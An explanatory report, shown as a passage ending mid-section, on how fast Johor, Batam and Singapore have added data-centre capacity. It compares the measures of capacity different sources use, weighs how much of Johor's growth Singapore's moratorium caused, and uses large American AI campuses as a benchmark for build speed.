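# How fast Johor, the Gulf states and other new hubs have added data-centre capacity, and how well outsiders could see it

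## What counts as data-centre capacity, and what counts as fast?

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers for storing data and running software. Large data centres were long concentrated in a few places, including Northern Virginia, Frankfurt, Tokyo and Singapore. New hubs have joined them since about 2020. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, attracted developers after Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have set out to use their energy, land and state capital to build computing capacity, and several smaller hosts have begun to do the same.

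The interest is partly strategic and partly due to the size of the sites. AI models run on specialised chips, and the United States licenses exports of the most advanced ones, so where data centres are built affects who can use those chips. In late November 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, ranked Nusajaya, a Johor campus owned by the operator DayOne, fifth in the world by power among the AI data centres it follows, behind four American sites. Yet published figures for the same place in the same year often differ several-fold, and much of the difference is due to people counting different things.

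### From announcement to load

Data-centre capacity is usually measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Floor area is a poor guide, because a hall full of AI chips can use many times the power of an ordinary hall of the same size.

A project normally begins when the developer announces the size it hopes to reach. The developer then acquires land, obtains permits and signs a supply agreement with the electricity utility. That agreement sets the contracted maximum demand, the highest power the data centre may draw. Builders clear the ground and put up the building shells. The site is energised once the utility has connected it and it can draw power. The operator or its tenants then install servers and start running them. The order varies. Some developers secure power before they own the land, and some announce nothing until construction is well under way.

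Pipeline capacity is capacity in buildings that are not yet ready, from half-built halls to projects that have only been announced. Surveys differ in what they count as pipeline. Capacity becomes operational when the building is finished and able to serve customers, even if it has no computers inside. Operational capacity is measured in IT power, the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and losses. Load is the power that data centres actually draw, which Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), the utility of Peninsular Malaysia, reports as "load utilisation".

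Pipeline capacity is the weakest guide to what will be built. SynMax, a firm that sells satellite monitoring of building sites, reports in *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) that developers had promised to open nearly 600 projects, totalling over 30 GW, in 2026. By April 2026 the firm thought that about 200 projects, totalling 10 GW, were likely to open that year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that the data firm Sightline Climate had found a similar problem worldwide. Up to 11 GW due within the year showed no sign of construction, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months.

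Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, links the power that reaches a site to the power that reaches its computers:

**total facility power = IT power × PUE**

At a PUE of 1.4, every 100 MW of computing needs another 40 MW for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Operators usually publish an annual average, which is the whole site's energy use divided by the computers' energy use. Google's was 1.09 in 2025. For capacity, the relevant ratio is the one at peak load, which tends to be a little higher because cooling works hardest on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls this peak PUE and assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run computing at very large scale) and 1.4 for everyone else. The higher figure is probably the better guess for Johor, because it is hot all year and much of its space is colocation, which operators build and lease to others.

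Around the end of November 2026, the 99 sites that Epoch AI covered had 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power, about 30% more. Epoch AI estimates that, at a PUE of 1.4, the chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems use about 41 MW of every 100 MW that a site draws at its peak. The rest goes to cooling, losses, and the processors, switches and other equipment around the chips.

Suppose a developer plans a campus of six identical buildings, each with 50 MW of IT power. It has announced all six and bought the land for them. The planning authority has permitted three, and the supply agreement covers those three. Their combined IT power is 150 MW, which at a PUE of 1.4 gives a contracted maximum demand of 210 MW. Two buildings are finished and energised, and the third is a steel frame. One tenant has moved in, with equipment that would need 30 MW at full load. On average it uses 60% of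 that, or 18 MW, and cooling and losses bring the reading at the utility's meter to 25 MW.

| Stage | What the figure covers | Measure | MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, land | Six buildings | Planned IT power | 300 |
| Permit | Three buildings | Permitted IT power | 150 |
| Supply agreement | Three buildings, with cooling and losses | Contracted maximum demand | 210 |
| Construction | The third building | Pipeline under construction (IT power) | 50 |
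| Energised | Two buildings, with cooling and losses | Total facility power | 140 |
| Ready for customers | Two buildings | Operational capacity (IT power) | 100 |
| Chips installed | The tenant's equipment | Installed IT power | 30 |
| In use | Everything running, at the meter | Load | 25 |

On the same day, a press release can accurately list this campus at 300 MW, a market survey at 100 MW and the utility at 25 MW. Its pipeline is 200 MW in a survey that counts every planned building and 50 MW in one that counts only active construction. Converting between measures can also introduce errors. Someone who knows only the 210 MW contract, and assumes a hyperscaler's PUE of 1.2, will estimate the campus's IT power at 175 MW instead of 150 MW.

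Even a successful data centre can have a low load. Average consumption at AI data centres is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, and new halls take time to fill. But a meter reading does not show whether tenants are still moving into a building or there is no demand for it.

Capacity figures for real campuses cause the same confusion. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the campus at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, at 0.6 GW operational. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational there. Cooling and losses explain some of the gap, because Epoch AI's figure was total facility power, while Oracle's matches the IT power of two buildings at 103 MW each. The rest was a disagreement about how many buildings had opened, since 0.6 GW fits four buildings, not two. Epoch AI's running record of the site, *OpenAI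 Stargate Abilene*, now dates the opening of the third and fourth buildings to 23 May. Even that date may be too early, because Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026), citing the developer, Crusoe, reported that they were still offline in June.

Loose wording also blurs the difference between capacity and actual power use. An Epoch AI summary page describes the Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as "drawing" 1,037 MW, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* explains that this number is the site's capacity and that a site need not run at full capacity at all times.

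Megawatts also don't measure how much computing a site can do. The common unit for that is the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Epoch AI sets at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The two units can rank sites differently. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts that campus at about 818,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026. Abilene had about 1,019,000 in November on less power, 824 MW, because its Nvidia chips do more per watt than Amazon's Trainium2. Growth rates also depend on the unit. In Epoch AI's data, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months in power and every seven months in computing. For most sites, though, outsiders know neither the type nor the number of chips. They estimate computing from IT power and a guess at the hardware, so any error in the megawatts also affects the computing estimate, and IT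 power is the safer basis for comparing countries.

### Three measures of speed

The simplest measure of speed is MW added per year, which is the increase in operational IT power over a period divided by the number of years. It shows how much usable capacity was added, but it favours large markets. Dividing operational IT power at the end of the period by operational IT power at the start corrects for market size. A third measure, the number of months from ground-breaking to first power, shows how quickly builders and utilities finish a particular project, whatever the size of the market.

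Press releases often report growth as a multiple of starting capacity. These multiples mislead badly when the starting capacity is close to zero, and they are undefined when it is zero. Suppose one region grows from 5 MW to 100 MW in two years while another grows from 1,000 MW to 1,500 MW. The first has grown twentyfold and the second only 1.5-fold, even though the second added 500 MW and the first added 95 MW.

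The choice of starting date distorts growth figures just as much. In Epoch AI's dated series, Nusajaya had 50 MW of IT power at the end of 2024, 240 MW in January 2026 and 473 MW in October 2026. The campus therefore grew more than ninefold in the 21 months from the first date, but only about doubled from the second. Yet construction was speeding up, with about 335 MW added per year over the shorter period, compared with about 240 MW over the longer one.

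Build times have a different weakness, because they leave out any wait for power before construction starts. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that shells take 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets, but that the average wait for power is four years, a figure from the property firm JLL. A developer that waited four years for a connection and then built in 16 months has the same build time as one that was connected at once and also built in 16 months. First power can also mean one small hall or several hundred megawatts. A build time therefore needs to be reported with the capacity that opened on that date and, where published, the date of the application for power.

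### The American yardstick

The best public benchmark for "fast" comes from the largest American AI campuses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the sites in its database took, or were on course to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total facility power.

For that range, Epoch AI counts from visible land clearing or construction, which it checks against satellite images or local permits. It considers a site "first operational", the equivalent of first power here, at the earliest sign of live load or of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place. Without better evidence, it assumes this happens 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if the equipment is still missing. The last milestone is the earliest date on which total facility power reaches 1 GW. The campus may be far from complete by then,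 and because permits and images arrive at intervals, its true capacity may already be 1.2 or 1.5 GW.

That range dates from November 2025. Its shortest time, 12 months for the Colossus 2 campus in Memphis, was then still a projection by the owner, xAI (now SpaceXAI). The table below checks three campuses, using dates and IT power from site records to November 2026. In the table, a campus crosses 1 GW at the first record where its IT power times PUE exceeds 1,000 MW, using a PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for Abilene. Colossus 2 exceeds 1,000 MW with either value.

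| Campus | Construction start | First power, with IT power | Months to first power | 1 GW of facility power | Months to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 9 Feb 2024 | 23 Jun 2025, 398 MW | 16 | 23 Mar 2026 | 25 |
| Abilene | 31 May 2024 | 26 Sep 2025, 103 MW | 16 | 1 Nov 2026 | 29 |
| Colossus 2 | 28 Feb 2025 | 19 Oct 2025, 239 MW | 8 | 15 Jun 2026 | 16 |

The start date for Colossus 2 is the date of its first entry in the database, which lists zero capacity, so the actual start could be somewhat earlier. New Carlisle and Abilene took equally long to reach first power, but one opened with nearly four times the capacity of the other.

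All three passed 1 GW later than the institute had forecast in November 2025, New Carlisle by about two months and the others by about four. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio was due to pass 1 GW in May 2026. Around the end of November it had 676 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI, which is less than 1 GW of facility power even at a PUE of 1.4. Delays of a few months are therefore ordinary for the world's best-funded builders, and a similar delay in Johor or Abu Dhabi would not by itself mean a project is slow.

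These dates are estimates, and some are rough. The first-power date for New Carlisle is inferred from roofs that had been complete for over five months, and Amazon confirmed only in October 2025 that about 500,000 chips were running there. The November date for Abilene is extrapolated from how long an earlier building took. Epoch AI expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time, and an error of that size can shift a site's estimated date for reaching a given capacity by months. Cleanview's own satellite analysis, however, also gives March 2026 as the month New Carlisle passes 1 GW.

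The sample makes American builders look faster than they typically are, because it consists of giant projects that obtained land, money and power. In the new hubs, a large campus can fairly be called fast if it gets first power within about 16 months of ground-breaking, and eight months is exceptional. Few sites there are close to 1 GW, so MW added per year is the more useful comparison for whole countries. New Carlisle added about 385 MW of IT power a year between land clearing and its latest recorded opening, and Abilene added about 340 MW, so a country that adds 350 MW a year is building about as fast as one such campus.

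## How far did Singapore's moratorium send demand to Johor?

The growth in Johor that Singapore's moratorium might explain came later, and was much smaller, than popular accounts suggest. These accounts usually start with Singapore. pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026) says the moratorium "redirected hyperscalers to Malaysia", and Borneo Bulletin's *Byte-sized potential* says Johor grew from 10 MW to 1.3 GW between 2019 and 2022, while the pause was in force. But JLL's *Johor Bahru* (2025) puts the state at 10 MW in 2021, and DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025), a survey of Singapore, Johor and Indonesia's nearby Riau Islands, counted only 487 MW live in Johor in mid-2025. The 1.3 GW presumably includes projects that had not yet been built.

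### What Singapore stopped, and what it has allowed since

Singapore's government told the industry about the pause in 2019. It stopped releasing state land for data centres and halted their development on existing state land, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), a reply to parliament. The ministry was worried about the pace of building. In the five years before the reply, the government had approved 14 data centres on industrial state land, with 768 MW of IT power. In the five years before that, it had approved 12, with 307 MW. Data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020, according to ITPro's *Why Singapore stopped building data centres*. The Economic Development Board also cited their land and water use and carbon emissions.

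In January 2022 MTI announced in its *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) that it had completed its review and would be "more selective" from then on. Operators now compete for capacity in occasional calls for applications, which EDB runs with the Infocomm Media Development Authority. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* names the winners of the first call, and its *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) names those of the second.

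| Call | Date of award | MW | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, opened July 2022 | July 2023 | About 80 | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft |
| Second, opened December 2025 | August 2026 (provisional) | 200 | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (50 each) |

Each call drew more than 20 proposals, so at least four in five failed. The winners have also had to wait. GDS, a Chinese operator whose former international arm is now called DayOne, received 20 MW in the pilot, and DayOne planned to open the first phase in 2026 (News Hub Asia, *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*). Equinix expected to open its 20 MW in early 2027 (The Straits Times, *Equinix to build 6th data centre in Singapore with 348M investment*, 2024). The end of the pause therefore changed very little for customers who needed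 space in 2023 or 2024.

In May 2024, between the two calls, the government promised at least 300 MW of new capacity in the next few years and a further 200 MW for operators that use green energy. These promises were part of its Green Data Centre Roadmap, according to EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third*. Applicants in the second call had to commit to a PUE of 1.25 or better at full load, according to Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application*, and the four winners have promised to draw more than half their power from green sources. All four must build on Jurong Island, an industrial site off the south-west coast. The government has reserved 20 hectares there for a data-centre park of up to 700 MW, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*.

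In March 2026 the digital ministry told parliament that Singapore has no fixed ceiling on capacity, but that it allocates new capacity mainly through these calls (MDDI, 2026). EDB plans to review the need for a third call in 2028, 18 to 24 months after the August 2026 awards. Parliament also tightened supervision of existing data centres in October 2026, when it passed a law requiring operators to have a licence for any site with at least 3 MW of IT load (CNA, *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*, 2026).

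Singapore's own growth over the same period is harder to measure. The trade ministry put total capacity at about 1 GW of IT power in 2021, and MDDI (2026) put it at more than 1.4 GW in February 2026. Some of the increase is probably real, since projects approved before the pause were still opening. But the 2026 figure is not specified as IT power, so it may also include cooling and other overhead. At a PUE (the ratio of total facility power to IT power) of 1.4, 1 GW of IT power would correspond to 1.4 GW in total. DC Byte described Johor's live capacity in mid-2025 as about half of Singapore's, which would put Singapore at about 1 GW of IT power.

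### What can move across the strait

Spillover here means demand that would have gone to Singapore but goes to a neighbour instead. It depends first on distance. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so 50 km of cable adds roughly half a millisecond to a round trip. Real routes are longer and network equipment adds delay, but few users would notice. Singapore's officials have also supported spillover. Tech Stories' *Batam's moment of truth arrives* describes an EDB strategy of encouraging data centres within about 50 km of the island. In the 2023 awards, EDB listed links with offshore data centres among the strengths of the winning bids.

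DC Byte expects Singapore to keep financial services, high-security cloud systems and anything that must connect to many other networks. AI training can go almost anywhere, because it consists of long calculations on fixed data with no user waiting for a reply. Johor therefore competes for training work with sites all over the world, as Chandler (2025) points out in *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom*. For the same reason, a company looking for somewhere to train a model in 2024 might never have considered Singapore.

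Johor's main attraction is room to build. Equinix's 20 MW in Singapore will occupy a nine-storey building, whereas developers in Johor build low-rise campuses, typically of 200 to 300 MW, and add halls as tenants arrive. Electricity is also cheap. AMRO, an organisation that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, found that Malaysia's average tariff in 2024 was the lowest among the five large Southeast Asian economies it compared. A tariff change in July 2025 may have raised data centres' bills by 10% to 14%, according to AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026).

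Being next to Singapore also gives Johor cheap access to the city's undersea cables and to engineers who can cross the border when something breaks. The Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone, which the two governments agreed in January 2025, should make this easier. It offers tax breaks, smoother trade and freer movement of skilled workers. JLL describes the zone as aimed specifically at data centres, but AMRO describes a general scheme to attract investment, which fits those terms better. The zone came too late to explain much of the 487 MW that DC Byte counted about six months after the agreement, since developers must have started nearly all of that capacity earlier.

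### The case for the moratorium

The strongest evidence is the timing of the first moves. Johor had always been next door to Singapore, yet AMRO puts its capacity at almost zero in 2020. GDS committed itself while the pause was in force. On a November 2021 earnings call, GDS Holdings (2021) described two sites to the north and south of the Singapore hub: land at Nusajaya Tech Park in Johor, where DayOne now has its giant campus, and a planned 28 MW project on the Indonesian island of Batam. By March 2022, GDS Holdings (2022) was calling the plan "Singapore Plus" and expected to start construction within months. AI demand cannot explain those purchases, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

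People in the industry gave the same explanation at the time. Michael Murphy of the construction consultancy Linesight argued in a news release distributed by Publicnow (2023) that the moratorium had turned operators towards "Tier two" places such as Johor and Batam. The pilot awards also support this reading. GDS, Microsoft and ByteDance all have data centres in Johor and won capacity in Singapore, so they wanted to be in Singapore and might have taken more capacity there if the government had offered it.

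In 2024 Johor had 397 MW of existing data-centre capacity, compared with 107 MW in the Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur, according to figures from the property firm Knight Frank that AMRO reproduces. The Klang Valley has hosted data centres since the 1990s. It has the same utility and national tax incentives as Johor, so cheap Malaysian power and generous tax treatment cannot account for the gap. Johor may have had more suitable land, but the obvious difference is that it is next to Singapore, while the Klang Valley is some 300 km away.

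### The case against it

GDS told investors in 2021 that its regional strategy was "driven by the requirements of our home market customers", meaning Chinese companies expanding abroad. It had just signed a cooperation agreement with a large Chinese cloud provider, and it did not describe its customers as displaced from Singapore. These customers would have needed computing in Southeast Asia even without Singapore's pause, but the pause probably influenced where they put it. AMRO adds that Malaysia appeals to both Chinese and American investors as neutral ground, and American chip rules later affected that appeal.

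Most of Johor's capacity also opened after Singapore lifted the pause. Rangu Salgame, who runs the operator Princeton Digital Group, told Chandler in 2025 that three years earlier the heads of the global technology companies would never have heard of Johor. If that is roughly true, many of the largest tenants chose the state after the moratorium ended. Chandler also cites Knight Frank figures showing more than $10 billion of data-centre investment in Malaysia in 2023 and about three times as much in 2024, when AI companies everywhere were looking for electricity.

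This argument from timing has two weaknesses. Singapore awarded only about 80 MW between the end of the moratorium and August 2026, so the shortage continued for years afterwards. A data centre that opened in Johor in 2024 may also have begun with a decision made in 2021 or 2022.

Malaysia's own policies are harder to dismiss as a cause. TNB launched its Green Lane Pathway in 2023, aiming to cut the time it takes to connect a data centre to the grid from more than three years to 12 months. New digital-infrastructure companies can claim an investment tax allowance of 60% or 100% of their capital spending, or choose a reduced income-tax rate of 10% or 15%. Michael Freeman of the consultancy Turner & Townsend, in Newswav's *Southeast Asia's data centre boom reshapes regional tech landscape*, attributes Malaysia's speed largely to standardised permits and predictable allocation of power and water.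 The property firm Cushman & Wakefield (2024) reported that Malaysia's operational capacity had grown 80% in half a year. The head of its regional data-centre team named several causes, including spillover from Singapore and how quickly developers could build.

Some of the demand that moved to Johor would have moved without the moratorium, perhaps a few years later, because Singapore's land and power were already scarce. The moratorium was a response to that scarcity. Cushman & Wakefield's *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (2026) attributes hyperscale expansion beyond the region's traditional hubs to power constraints and finds about half of the region's capacity under construction in Southeast Asia.

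### Batam, the other neighbour

Batam is a useful comparison because it is as close to Singapore as Johor is and faced the same moratorium. GDS's site in Batam's Nongsa Digital Park is 25 km from Singapore. DC Byte's *Batam* calls the island a spillover market that emerged at the peak of the moratorium, but for several years it had little beyond small, older facilities owned by Indonesian telecoms companies.

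Batam's recent capacity is hard to determine because the sources count different things. DC Byte's survey covers all live capacity on the island, while JLL's *Batam* (2025) gives the capacity in full use at Nongsa Digital Park. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) uses satellite images and company statements to track the largest site, where Oracle leases buildings from DayOne. Baxtel's *Batam Data Center Market* adds up sites by operator.

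| Date | MW of IT power | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 33 | DayOne's first two buildings |
| Mid-2025 | 8 | Everything live in Batam |
| August 2025 | About 6 | Capacity in full use at Nongsa Digital Park |
| Spring 2026 | 63 | Operating sites of DayOne, BW Digital and Gaw Capital |
| April 2026 | 72 | DayOne's three buildings |

Sources disagree on how much capacity Batam had in operation in mid-2025. Epoch AI treats DayOne's first two buildings as operational from May, because Oracle had announced that its Batam cloud region was available and both buildings looked complete in June. JLL reported in August that DayOne had only 5 MW in operation. The surveys may have counted only halls already handed to a tenant, while Epoch AI counted whole buildings. Satellite images also cannot show whether a finished building has all the power it needs. On these figures, Johor had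 13 to 60 times Batam's operational capacity in mid-2025. By mid-2026 Batam had about 100 MW, if Baxtel is right that BW Digital's 24 MW had opened.

A shortage of power seems to have been the main obstacle. JLL expected it to limit growth until 2026 or 2027 and noted that operators were buying land in the meantime. The DayOne site took 34 months from land clearing to first operation, about twice as long as the large American campuses at New Carlisle and Abilene. Bureaucracy added to the difficulty. AMRO notes that Indonesia, unlike Malaysia and Singapore, has no single office to approve investments, and that delays in granting tax exemptions put investors off.

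Large projects have followed now that more power is available. BP Batam (2026), the island's development authority, reports that DayOne signed an agreement in April 2026 for 450 MW of electricity for a second campus, to be supplied in phases during 2026 and 2027. BTW Media's *Firmus, Nvidia plan 360MW AI hub in Batam* describes a 360 MW project in the same industrial park, due to start operating in early 2027. Both sources probably describe the same development, since 360 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.25 would need exactly 450 MW.

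Batam is also close to Singapore but had no boom, so the moratorium alone was not enough to create one. Johor may still have needed the moratorium for its own boom, because the two places were competing for the same customers. DC Byte notes that Johor captured a significant share of the spillover, which probably included some of the demand that Batam failed to attract.

### Would a more open Singapore take demand back?

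AMRO thinks that Singapore's new scheme poses no major challenge to Johor, because its terms may suit some retail operators, which lease space in small amounts, but make less economic sense for hyperscalers. The pilot results weaken that argument, since Microsoft and ByteDance were both among the winners. The small size of the awards is a better reason to agree with AMRO. Singapore has allocated about 280 MW since 2019, less than the 324 MW that DC Byte found under construction in Johor in mid-2025.

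JLL's Sum Chun Kit went further, telling Nikkei Asia that Johor has "clearly grown beyond just being a spillover market", as reported in TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026*. JLL earns money from property deals and so has an interest in saying this, but DC Byte reached much the same conclusion. The two views imply different outcomes if Singapore quickly fills its 700 MW park on Jurong Island. If Johor is safe only because Singapore offers so little capacity, it would face real competition for the tenants who most want to be near the city. If JLL is right, AI developers looking for hundreds of megawatts at a time would hardly notice.

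### What share of the growth?

Singapore's own approvals give a rough upper limit on how much demand the moratorium sent to Johor. Singapore approved 768 MW in five years, or 154 MW a year. If all of it came in the four years before the pause took full effect, the rate was 192 MW a year. Three years at those rates would have produced roughly 460 to 580 MW. Johor added about 477 MW between 2021 and mid-2025, so the moratorium could account for all of that growth if all the capacity Singapore turned away went to Johor.

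The moratorium almost certainly accounts for less. Some of the lost capacity was for banks and other users who would not leave Singapore, and some went to places other than Johor. Singapore could hardly have kept approving data centres at its old pace, and Chinese companies were expanding into the region regardless. Attributing about half of Johor's growth to mid-2025 to the moratorium seems reasonable, though the evidence would also fit a third or three-quarters.

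The share of planned capacity is much smaller. If Singapore had continued at its old pace from 2020 to mid-2025, it would have approved 770 to 980 MW more than the 80 MW it did award. DC Byte's total for Johor in mid-2025, from live halls to early plans, was 5,775 MW. Even if Johor had received all of Singapore's lost approvals, they would make up only 13% to 17% of that total. The moratorium's share of capacity opened since then, such as the 233 MW that Nusajaya alone added between January and October 2026, is probably closer to that range than to a half.

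## How fast has Johor grown, and what now limits it?

Johor's operational capacity rose from about 10 MW at the start of 2021 to 1,110 MW in mid-2026, with more than 90% of the increase coming after 2023. Since the end of 2023, the state has added about 400 MW of IT power a year, slightly more than Amazon's New Carlisle campus alone has added. Demand and funding could probably sustain that pace for several more years, but the local grid may not, because substations and lines are under the most strain in the districts where developers most want to build.

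### Operational capacity by year

No public survey covers the whole period, so the series below combines several. The first figure, 10 MW at the start of 2021, comes from DC Byte and is cited in w.media's *Johor* (2024). The same article gives 1,500 MW for 2024, but that total includes unbuilt projects. The 397 MW for 2024 is a Knight Frank estimate reproduced by AMRO. Most of the other figures are from Cushman & Wakefield, which counts the IT power of hyperscale, colocation, edge and telecoms sites, but not other companies' private facilities. Its *Asia Pacific Data Centre H1 2024 Update* (2024) put Johor at 231 MW, and *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) reports the firm's figures for 2023 and mid-2026.

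Three points in the table are calculated from the same firm's growth figures. Caillavet (2025), in *APAC Data Centre Pipeline Grew 16% in H1 on AI-Driven Demand*, reports that Johor added 160 MW in the first half of 2025, a rise of 40%. It must have started the year with about 400 MW and reached about 560 MW by June. Subtracting the 212 MW that opened in the first half of 2026 from the mid-2026 total gives just under 900 MW for the end of 2025.

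| Date | Operational capacity (MW) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | 10 | DC Byte, via w.media |
| 2023, probably December | 94 | Cushman & Wakefield, via Yaacob |
| Mid-2024 | 231 | Cushman & Wakefield |
| 2024, month not given | 397 | Knight Frank, via AMRO |
| End of 2024 | About 400 | Calculated from Caillavet |
| Mid-2025 | 487 | DC Byte |
| Mid-2025 | About 560 | Calculated from Caillavet |
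| End of 2025 | About 898 | Calculated from Yaacob |
| Mid-2026 | 1,110 | Cushman & Wakefield |

Yaacob gives no month for Johor's 94 MW, but December 2023 fits the firm's national figures. Malaysia's capacity grew 80% in the first half of 2024 to 350 MW, so it was about 194 MW at the end of 2023. Subtracting Johor's 94 MW leaves about 100 MW for the rest of the country, close to the 119 MW there six months later.

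In this series, Johor added about 28 MW a year from 2021 to 2023, 306 MW in 2024, 498 MW in 2025 and 212 MW in the first half of 2026. About 338 MW had opened in the second half of 2025. A few large buildings can account for that drop, so it isn't yet evidence of a slowdown.

Growth multiples are much less informative. Capacity grew 111-fold from the start of 2021 but only twelvefold from the end of 2023, although nearly all the building happened in the shorter period. *What is propelling Malaysia’s data centre boom?*, by the law firm White & Case, gives an average growth rate of 145% a year from 2019 to 2024, which would multiply capacity about 88 times over the five years. If Johor ended with 400 MW, it would have started with less than 5 MW, about enough for one small data centre.

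The sources use different methods, so mixing them can distort the growth rate. DC Byte's count for mid-2025 is 13% below Cushman & Wakefield's estimate. Johor added 550 MW over the following year by Cushman & Wakefield's estimates alone, but 623 MW if DC Byte's count is the starting point. Knight Frank's figure also leaves the rate uncertain, because it has no month. Johor has since added 357 MW a year if the figure dates from mid-2024, or 475 MW a year if it dates from December 2024. The later date is more likely, since Cushman & Wakefield counted only 231 MW in June 2024.

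The latest figure has less independent support than it seems to. *Johor's data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries* (Mustaffa, 2026) attributes the same 1,110 MW to Knight Frank. Two firms counting separately would be unlikely to arrive at exactly the same number, so probably either one took it from the other or the newspaper confused them. AMRO estimates 860 to 1,000 MW for the whole of Malaysia at the end of 2025, and the lower end of that range is below Cushman & Wakefield's figure for Johor alone. An error of 10% or 15% in Johor's total is therefore quite possible, but it would not change the finding that rapid growth began in 2024.

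### From land purchase to first power

Princeton Digital Group's campus at Sedenak Tech Park is the best-documented fast project. The company agreed to buy 31 acres there from the state-owned developer JLand in May 2023, according to Mingtiandi. Invest Johor's *Priceton Digital Group Secures Funding for AI Campus in Johor* describes a 52 MW first phase due in June 2024, within 12 months of the start of construction. On 3 July 2024 Princeton Digital Group (2024) announced that it had delivered the phase and TNB had energised it.

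The project therefore took about 14 months from the land deal to first power. The company says first power came about 12 months after construction started, which is consistent with the date of the land deal. Abilene and New Carlisle each took 16 months to build, but Abilene opened with twice as much capacity and New Carlisle with more than seven times as much.

The rest of the campus has taken longer. The company finished the structure of its third building in late 2025, and Baxtel's *Princeton PDG* lists that building as operational in 2026. It lists the fourth as under construction for 2027, four years after the land purchase. TNB's account makes the project sound faster. In *TNB Eyes 5,000 MW By 2035 To Support Malaysia’s Data Centre Expansion* (Saraswathi, 2025), the utility's chief retail officer describes a 190 MW campus that TNB energised within 12 months, but only the first 52 MW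 had power that soon. The 190 MW may include cooling and losses, since a campus with 150 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.27 would need about that much.

DayOne's much larger Nusajaya campus started more slowly. GDS, DayOne's former parent, told investors about the land in November 2021. By February 2024, GDS had 23% of Johor's live capacity, according to DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024), so its first halls there opened within 27 months of the announcement. Those halls were almost certainly at Nusajaya, because GDS was still building its other Johor campus, Kempas, in mid-2024.

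Nusajaya also fell behind schedule before it sped up. In mid-2024 Cushman & Wakefield listed 90 MW under construction there, due to open that year. Epoch AI lists only 50 MW in operation at the end of 2024, so if both are right, at least 40 MW was late. About nine-tenths of the campus's 473 MW opened after 2024, more than three years after GDS first described the site.

A third project shows that the wait before construction can be longer than the construction itself. TM Nxera, a joint venture between Telekom Malaysia and Singtel's data-centre company, had announced a 65 MW data centre in Iskandar Puteri by mid-2024 and planned to open it in 2026. A neighbour told Mustaffa that land clearing began only in 2025 and that the pylons went up in 2026. Even if the site opens on time, it will do so more than two years after the announcement.

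Delays were common across the state. The mid-2024 survey lists about 348 MW under construction and due to open in 2024, but Johor's operational capacity rose by only about 169 MW in the second half of that year, so roughly half of the expected capacity was late.

### What made the speed possible

Johor could connect data centres quickly because Peninsular Malaysia had more power stations than it needed. The reserve margin is the percentage by which generating capacity exceeds peak demand. AMRO cites a projected margin of 28% to 36% for 2024 to 2030, compared with an International Energy Agency guideline of 20% to 35%. The peninsula had about 27 GW of capacity at the end of 2024, and the energy minister put peak demand at 21.3 GW for 2026, according to EdgeProp. That leaves nearly 6 GW for emergencies and growth. If every data centre operating in Johor in mid-2026 ran at full power with a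 PUE of 1.4, they would draw about 1.6 GW.

Developers could also buy industrial land in large pieces. The federal and state governments backed big technology parks with roads, fibre and power in places such as Sedenak and Nusajaya, and other landowners followed. Microsoft agreed to buy 123 acres at Kulai in a single deal. Space in the best-known parks has since become scarce, according to w.media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up*, but developers are still finding sites elsewhere. Yaacob lists three sales in the second quarter of 2026, covering 165 acres for US$254 million. That is enough land for about 800 MW at the density Princeton Digital Group planned for Sedenak.

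Tax incentives lowered the cost of building, although companies anywhere in Malaysia could claim them. AMRO describes tax allowances for new digital-infrastructure companies and a scheme called Malaysia Digital, which can exempt a company from import duties and from quotas on foreign staff. The duty exemption is valuable because Malaysia imports most data-centre equipment. Princeton Digital Group obtained Malaysia Digital status in October 2023, while building its first phase.

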